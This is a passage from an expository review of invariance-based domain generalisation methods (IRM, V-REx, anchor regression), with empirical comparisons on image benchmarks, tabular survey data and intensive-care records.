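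Small samples cause another problem. Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. Only the prediction 0 then satisfied the exact condition on the mean product. An analyst therefore has to keep λ finite, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

### The information bottleneck and other replies

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) trace some of IRM's failures to how much information the invariant features carry about the label. In the original coloured digits, these features are only partially informative, because the label is noisy and the colour gives extra information about it. When a person labels a clear photograph of an animal, however, the animal's shape determines the label and the background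 adds no information. Ahuja and colleagues call such invariant features fully informative and argue that most human-labelled data sets have them.

Suppose the label equals a feature X1, and a second feature X2 equals X1 in 90% of cases. Both features are always 0 or 1 in training. A classifier that predicts 1 when X1 + 0.5·X2 exceeds 0.75 never makes a mistake in training. It is therefore optimal in every training environment and satisfies IRM's condition, even though it uses X2. If X2 takes the value −10 in a new environment, the classifier always predicts 0. More training environments would not help if X2 were still 0 or 1 in all of them.

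Their remedy comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep no more information about the input than it needs to predict the label. They implement this by penalising the variance of the model's output. For linear models, they prove that the bottleneck penalty alone is enough when the invariant features are fully informative, even if the other features later take new values. In linear regression with partially informative features, the invariance penalty is also needed. In classification, however, the invariant features must stay within their training range. If the training data leave a gap between the two classes, several boundaries fit equally well, and no algorithm can determine which one will hold for new values in the gap.

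The experiments support the distinction, but no single method did best in all of them. In a simulated test with fully informative features and three environments, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%, while the bottleneck penalty reduced the error to zero with or without IRM. With six environments, the bottleneck penalty alone had an error rate of 2%, but combining it with IRM raised this to 43%. In a test with partially informative features and six environments, IRM had an error rate of 14%, the combination 19% and ordinary training 33%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when the analyst does not know which case applies, and think that better tuning would fix its failures.

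Others change the invariance condition itself. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. On two versions of the coloured digits, the twin had test losses of 0.64 and 0.29. IRM trained in the same way had losses of 0.69 and 0.47, and an ideal model had 0.58 and 0.24. The twin therefore improves on IRM on the problem IRM was designed for, but it does not address Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection about the number of environments.

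### Whether invariance can recover causal variables

Causal representation learning aims to recover the causal variables behind data such as images. An invariant relation to one target is not enough to identify them. Suppose a representation consists of an animal's size and leg length. Replacing these with their sum and difference preserves the information, and a suitable change to w then gives exactly the same predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues use this freedom to fix w at 1 in the practical version of IRM. IRM can therefore identify at most a predictor, or the information it uses, but not the separate variables. Sola and colleagues needed further assumptions to recover hidden variables even up to an affine transformation.

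Invariance in training also does not separate causes from stable effects, as the symptom score X3 showed. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the data would look the same whether the invariant features caused the label or the label caused them. Arjovsky and colleagues obtain the causal parents from invariance, but only if the predictor is invariant under *every* valid intervention on the system.

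Kamath and colleagues ask when invariance in a few environments extends to a whole family of them. Suppose a number θ indexes the environments, the features and target take finitely many values, and each probability is an analytic function of θ, which means that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough to find all the invariant representations, provided the analyst knows the distributions exactly. If the probabilities are only continuous in θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, for the same reason that continuity alone did not allow predictions for older patients. The two-environment result therefore depends heavily on the family being analytic, which is hard to judge for something like a collection of photographs. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that IRM's main generalisation guarantee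 covers only linear representations and predictors.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same data and the same procedure for choosing settings. The paper compared 14 methods on seven image data sets. One data set, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each method trains on three styles and predicts in the fourth, with each style held out in turn. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than 1%, according to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed showed that earlier gains had come largely from inconsistent evaluation.

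Krueger and colleagues added V-REx to the comparison on four of the data sets:

| Data set | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Even on the coloured digits, IRM and V-REx no longer have an advantage. These figures are averages over different test environments, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 66.9%, but the way settings were chosen probably explains much of the change. In this comparison, settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where a model that uses colour scores higher, as the earlier accuracies of 87.4% and 70.8% show.

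The results on photographs and drawings are less surprising if Ahuja and colleagues are right about human labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people assign labels almost deterministically and in the same way everywhere. PACS mainly changes how objects look, so it provides good evidence about changes of style but less about reversals of a strong training correlation, as in the coloured digits.

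More recent work has mostly strengthened the baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* quotes a 2025 claim that ERM++, a better-tuned form of ordinary training, outperforms all recent leading methods on DomainBed. New causal methods are still appearing, and some use the same tests. For example, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) evaluates its method on coloured digits, PACS and OfficeHome.

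*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports the best accuracy among the methods it compares on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, with average gains of 2.1, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points. It keeps the pretrained part of the network fixed so that differences come from the training objective and not from better image features. But ordinary training reaches only 62.2% on PACS in this set-up, compared with 85.7% in the table above, so the gains may not carry over to a network trained in full.

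High accuracy from a large pretrained model does not show that ordinary training has solved domain generalisation, because the model may have already seen similar environments in training. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes models pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from pairs of images and text, as among the most widely used starting points for vision tasks. If their training data contains many sketches, the sketches in PACS are not a new environment for them. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) as showing that the apparent success of large models at domain generalisation is often an illusion caused by such contamination.

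IRM and V-REx still do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training on the usual image benchmarks, as was found in 2020. The gains claimed in 2026 come from a different method in a restricted set-up and need independent replication. A fair comparison for large pretrained models would require excluding images in the style of the test environment from pretraining, then fine-tuning the same model with and without an invariance penalty.

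## Tests on real tabular and medical data

Because each column in a table of survey answers or hospital records has a meaning, people who know the subject can say which columns probably cause the target, then test whether those columns predict better in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They found no task in which the probable causes alone predicted better than all the available columns.

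### Sorting the features by hand

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of tabular data sets for which Gardner and colleagues had already fixed the training and test environments. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the target could hardly affect it. The larger group of "arguably causal" features also includes those that may both affect the target and respond to it, and those whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the target.

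For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after the diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The survey year and a person's state of residence belong to none of these groups.

| Task | What separates the environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
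| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | region (test: New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | education (test: no high-school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | region (test: the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | body-mass index (test: overweight or obese) | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | insurance (test: Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
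| Solving a problem in an online course | school | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

Some of the causal groups are far from complete. For death in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The vital signs that doctors routinely check appear only in the larger group.

### All features against the causes

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. Eight tasks had at least two training environments with enough data, so there they could also use methods that compare environments. They trained 23 types of model on those tasks and 12 on the others. They tried 50 settings for each type and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

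In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test environments, or tied for it within the 95% error bars. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the smaller causal group. The size of the advantage varied a lot. The plotted test accuracies, from always predicting the more common label up to the best model, span only about one percentage point for diabetes but about 20 for income. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

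When the environment changed, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features in seven tasks, so causal features did not offer greater stability in exchange for lower accuracy in those tasks. The drop was smaller with causal features only for death in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Such a model loses accuracy only if that outcome becomes less common, so its small drop is no evidence that it learned a stable relation. The drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

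In the five tasks with anti-causal features, these features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the test environment in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. This is less surprising given that the symptom score X3, also an effect of the target, helped in the same way.

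### Causal methods on the same tasks

IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods designed to find invariance automatically did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with several training environments. Their accuracy usually fell between that of the causal and arguably causal groups. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found similar features or had little predictive power.

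They could apply ICP to six tasks. In four of them, including income, it rejected every set of features. It found no causes of voting. For unemployment, it returned two features: whether the person had worked in the past week, and the person's relationship to the household member the survey uses as a reference. They classified the first as an effect of unemployment and the second as neither a cause nor an effect.

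These rejections suggest that the environment directly affects the target or that the model is wrong, but the size of the data probably also contributed. The income data tested with ICP covered about 121,000 people, enough for a test to detect differences between environments that hardly matter for prediction.

Two standard algorithms that estimate causal graphs from conditional independence fared no better. For diabetes, both returned high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. A third algorithm, which could handle only a random sample of 1,000 people, returned birth in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

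### Robustness checks

Mistakes in sorting the features could have produced the main result, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check for this. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. They also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. The conclusions held except in the task of predicting whether a pupil solves a problem in an online course, where some smaller feature sets beat the full set. All of these smaller sets left out the skill that the problem tests.

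The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal features. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. One possible explanation is that the models learned too little about skills that were rare in training. Even a relation that stays the same can be estimated badly where data are scarce.

The random subsets are a weaker check than their number suggests, because 23 features give about 8 million possible subsets and a random one usually drops informative features along with any unstable ones. The check makes it unlikely that better subsets are common, but a deliberate search for a stable set could still find one.

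### Why the result does not contradict the theory

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The worst-case guarantee for causal coefficients assumes that the recorded features include all the causal parents and that the test environment differs only by interventions on the features. Nastl and Hardt doubt that typical tabular data meet these assumptions.

Their own labels support this doubt. In the hypertension task, the environments are categories of body-mass index, and the labels include obesity among the likely causes of hypertension, so the difference between environments probably affects the target directly. In the income task, the state where a person lives is labelled arguably causal. No one in the training data lives in New England, so a model cannot learn how living in one of its states affects income. They also point out that social scientists rarely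 expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

Even when the assumptions hold, the shift may be too small for the causal features alone to predict better than all the features together. Nastl and Hardt simulated shifts of increasing strength in the features, the target and the hidden confounders. The causal features predicted better only when a strong shift affected just the anti-causal features, as in the two-hospital example.

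They also offer a reason why ordinary training may work so well. If environments are reweightings of one another, with weights that depend only on the features, the probability of each label given the features is the same in all of them. The best classifier in one environment is then also the best in the others. The full set of features is itself invariant, and leaving any of them out can only lose information. Large data sets with few features may come close to this case.

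Nastl and Hardt conclude that those who favour causal methods bear the burden of providing real data sets where the methods succeed. The evidence is strong that a forecaster with ordinary tabular data would be mistaken to use only the known causes. It is much weaker evidence about how well the true causal parents would predict if all of them had been recorded. It also does not cover anchor regression or DRIG, which were not tested.

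### The reply about labels and stability

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features called causal were often not the stable ones. They looked at income, voting and public health coverage, the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal features and all features. They used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift, which is a change between environments in how a feature relates to the target.

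Many of the features with the largest concept shift were labelled causal or arguably causal. They included race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with vision and thinking for public health coverage. Many non-causal features showed little or no concept shift, so they gave the full model reliable information that the causal model lacked. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders, and that the study did not really test the causal theory.

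This convincingly explains why the full model won, but it does not show which labels are wrong. A cause's relation to the target can also change when its covariance with another cause changes. Suppose Y := X1 + X2 + N_Y, and X1 has variance 1. If the covariance of X1 and X2 is 0.5 in one region and 0 in another, the slope of Y on X1 alone falls from 1.5 to 1, although the assignment of Y is the same in both. A feature that shows a concept shift when measured on its own may therefore still be a cause.

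In the public-coverage task, the environments are people with and without a disability, a split based partly on difficulties with vision or thinking. A model trained only on people without a disability could therefore learn very little about how such difficulties affect coverage. Disability may also help a person qualify for public coverage, in which case the environment directly affects the target.

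Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before including them. A forecaster can check this only by comparing training environments, since a comparison with the test environment would use information that is unavailable at prediction time. Half of the tasks had fewer than two training environments with enough data. Machlanski and colleagues do not retrain the models without the features that shifted, so they do not show how well a stable set would have predicted.

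Machlanski and colleagues note that, under the theory, the target's mechanism is expected to be stable only when all of its inputs are included, and a table rarely records them all. The missing inputs limit both what we can conclude about causal parents from Nastl and Hardt's result and how useful the theory is in practice, because a forecaster has the same incomplete table.

### A simulation in which the ranking reverses

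To show when causal features would win, Machlanski and colleagues simulate data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of features that they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test data, linear regression on all the features predicts better than regression on x alone. If s changes to −1, regression on x alone is better.

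When r is a single feature, a and b are 1, and x and r are independent with variance 1, regression on both features learns x + r. Its error in the test environment is then 1 + (1 − s)², while regression on x alone has error 1 + s².

| s in the test environment | Error of x alone | Error of x and r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as in training) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
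| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

In this system, the ranking changes once the relation has lost half its strength, even if the relation does not reverse. At s = 0.75, where the relation has lost only a quarter of its strength, the full model is still far ahead.

The simulation shows that relying on any relation that reverses harms prediction, but it gives no reason to expect causal relations to be more stable than others. The variable r appears in the equation that generates y, so it is a causal parent of y under the usual definition, and changing s changes the target's mechanism. The two-hospital example avoids this problem because the feature that shifts there is an effect of the target.

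### Whether a benchmark can show a benefit

If invariance helps only under large changes, a benchmark without them cannot measure its benefit. Machlanski and colleagues link this point to the reversal of a spurious correlation, a condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed in 2024. A correlation is spurious if it does not come from an effect of the feature on the target.

The same small system shows why such a condition matters. Take predictors of the form x + c·r, where c measures how much the predictor relies on r. As c rises from 0 to 1, the training error falls from 2 to 1. If s is 0.75 in the test environment, the test error also falls, from 1.56 to 1.06, with a minimum of 1 at c = 0.75, so predictors that do well in training mostly do well in the test. If s is −1, the test error rises from 2 to 5, and the predictor with the lowest training error has the highest test error.

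On a benchmark where accuracy in the training and test environments rises together, a method that gives up training accuracy for stability will nearly always look worse. Nastl and Hardt's results fit this pattern, since using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both environments. The same may be true of the image benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, where ordinary training was also hard to beat.

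The choice of environments can decide the result even when a reversal is present. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with the coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label is reversed in one of three environments. Adding a fourth environment where colour and label are less strongly correlated, but in the usual direction, leaves a wide gap between the worst and the median accuracy. If the relation is reversed in the fourth environment instead, the gap becomes much smaller, because a model tested on one reversed environment has now trained on the other. An average over test environments can hide such gaps, so a robustness benchmark should also report the worst case.

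This argument explains why negative results on many benchmarks are weak evidence against invariance, but it provides no evidence in favour of it. People could also use it to excuse any failure after the fact, unless someone checks for a reversal before comparing the methods. And if forecasters face shifts like those in TableShift, a benchmark without reversals is the right test for them.

### Anchor regression across intensive-care units

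The largest test of anchor regression so far uses hospital data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combines nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. Bühlmann co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent test of the method.

The hospitals differ in their equipment, treatment policies, patients and record-keeping. To test on one of the six core databases, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. They used the remaining three databases only for testing, after training on all six core databases, because they expected those three to differ most: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a children's hospital in China, and a Chinese hospital whose database covers only patients with a suspected infection.

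Two of the tasks were to predict blood levels of creatinine, which indicates kidney problems, 24 hours ahead and lactate, which indicates circulatory problems, 4 hours ahead. The other two were to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours. Each task had between 100 and 200 features, and the anchor was the database label.

Londschien and colleagues used linear anchor regression and a new tree-based version of anchor boosting that also handles classification. After growing each tree, the new version chooses the values in all the leaves together to minimise the anchor objective. It cannot choose them one leaf at a time because the penalty depends on the average residual of a whole database, whose patients are spread over many leaves. Choosing the values together appears to be crucial when γ is large, especially for classification. The new version has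 no worst-case guarantee like that of the linear method.

The baseline for each method was the same method with γ = 1, which applies no anchor penalty. For creatinine, anchor boosting with a larger γ reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases, two of which were among the three most different. For kidney injury, the usual score for detecting rare events improved by about 1% in some databases and about 4% at the children's hospital. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty tended to help in some databases, often the most different ones.

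### How much the gains are worth

To put a reduction of 1% in perspective, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the new hospital a local model would need to predict as well as the model trained elsewhere. They trained local models on random samples of increasing size, drew each sample 20 times, and took the median performance. For several databases, a good choice of γ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the outside model, so even some gains that looked minor were substantial by this measure.

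The children's hospital is an exception. Anchor regression reduced error most there, but this was only a modest improvement on a poor starting point. For creatinine, data from fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models.

These figures show what anchor regression can achieve with a well-chosen γ, but γ is hard to choose without data from the new hospital. Holding out one training database at a time usually led to a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most different ones, where the penalty could help most. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and anchor regression still lacks a reliable rule for large shifts.

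The theory gives limited help in choosing γ here. It assumes that hospitals are equally hard to predict apart from the shift, but in these data hospitals differed in difficulty by much more than the penalty improved predictions. Choosing γ to minimise the worst held-out error would therefore mostly reflect which hospital is hardest to predict. An analyst could instead set γ from the expected size of the shift, but in the linear models the best γ also depended on an ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small. When this ordinary penalty was ten times as strong, the best γ was about a tenth as large. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this.

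Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors for predicting lactate, including the diagnosis codes that hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. The patient's condition influences these codes, so they violate the assumption that nothing in the system affects the anchor. A γ above 1 still reduced the error in some databases. They interpret this as robustness to violations of the theory, but part of the gain may come from ordinary regularisation and have little to do with the direction of the shifts.

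The results are mildly encouraging compared with earlier work. Londschien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues in which many other domain generalisation methods gave little benefit over simple baselines on intensive-care data. They call their own result a rare success but acknowledge that it is not uniformly positive. Anchor regression had brought no gain in Shen and colleagues' much smaller heart-rate experiment.

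### When some local patients are available

Londschien and colleagues describe their out-of-distribution predictions as rather poor and recommend using data from the new hospital when possible. For linear models, they fit the local data while penalising departures from the coefficients learned elsewhere. For boosted trees, they keep the splits and update the leaf values.

The best strategy depends on the number of local patients. With very few, it is best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it is best to update that model, and with many, a model trained only on local patients is at least as good. For five of the six core databases, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as about 100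 local patients. The choice between a causal and an ordinary method therefore matters most before a hospital has collected many outcomes of its own.

### Changes in treatment and in record-keeping

Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical cases where causal knowledge might help. The first concerns a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, to identify patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because, as Caruana and colleagues pointed out, hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would remove the treatment that made their risk low.

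Here the prediction changes the environment, and someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can foresee which relation will break. The example gives a reason to ask how each correlation arose, but it doesn't measure any gain from a causal method. Caruana and colleagues used it to argue for models that people can inspect, and Schulam and Saria later used it to motivate causal models.

In the second case, Nestor and colleagues trained models on a Boston hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply after 2008, when a new information system changed how staff recorded measurements. The models remained accurate when experts first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one feature. Nastl and Hardt say that this supports causal modelling if the grouped features reflect causal relationships. A simpler reading is that the grouping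 gave each feature the same meaning before and after the change. That would help causal and ordinary models alike, and it requires understanding the measurements more than understanding what causes death.
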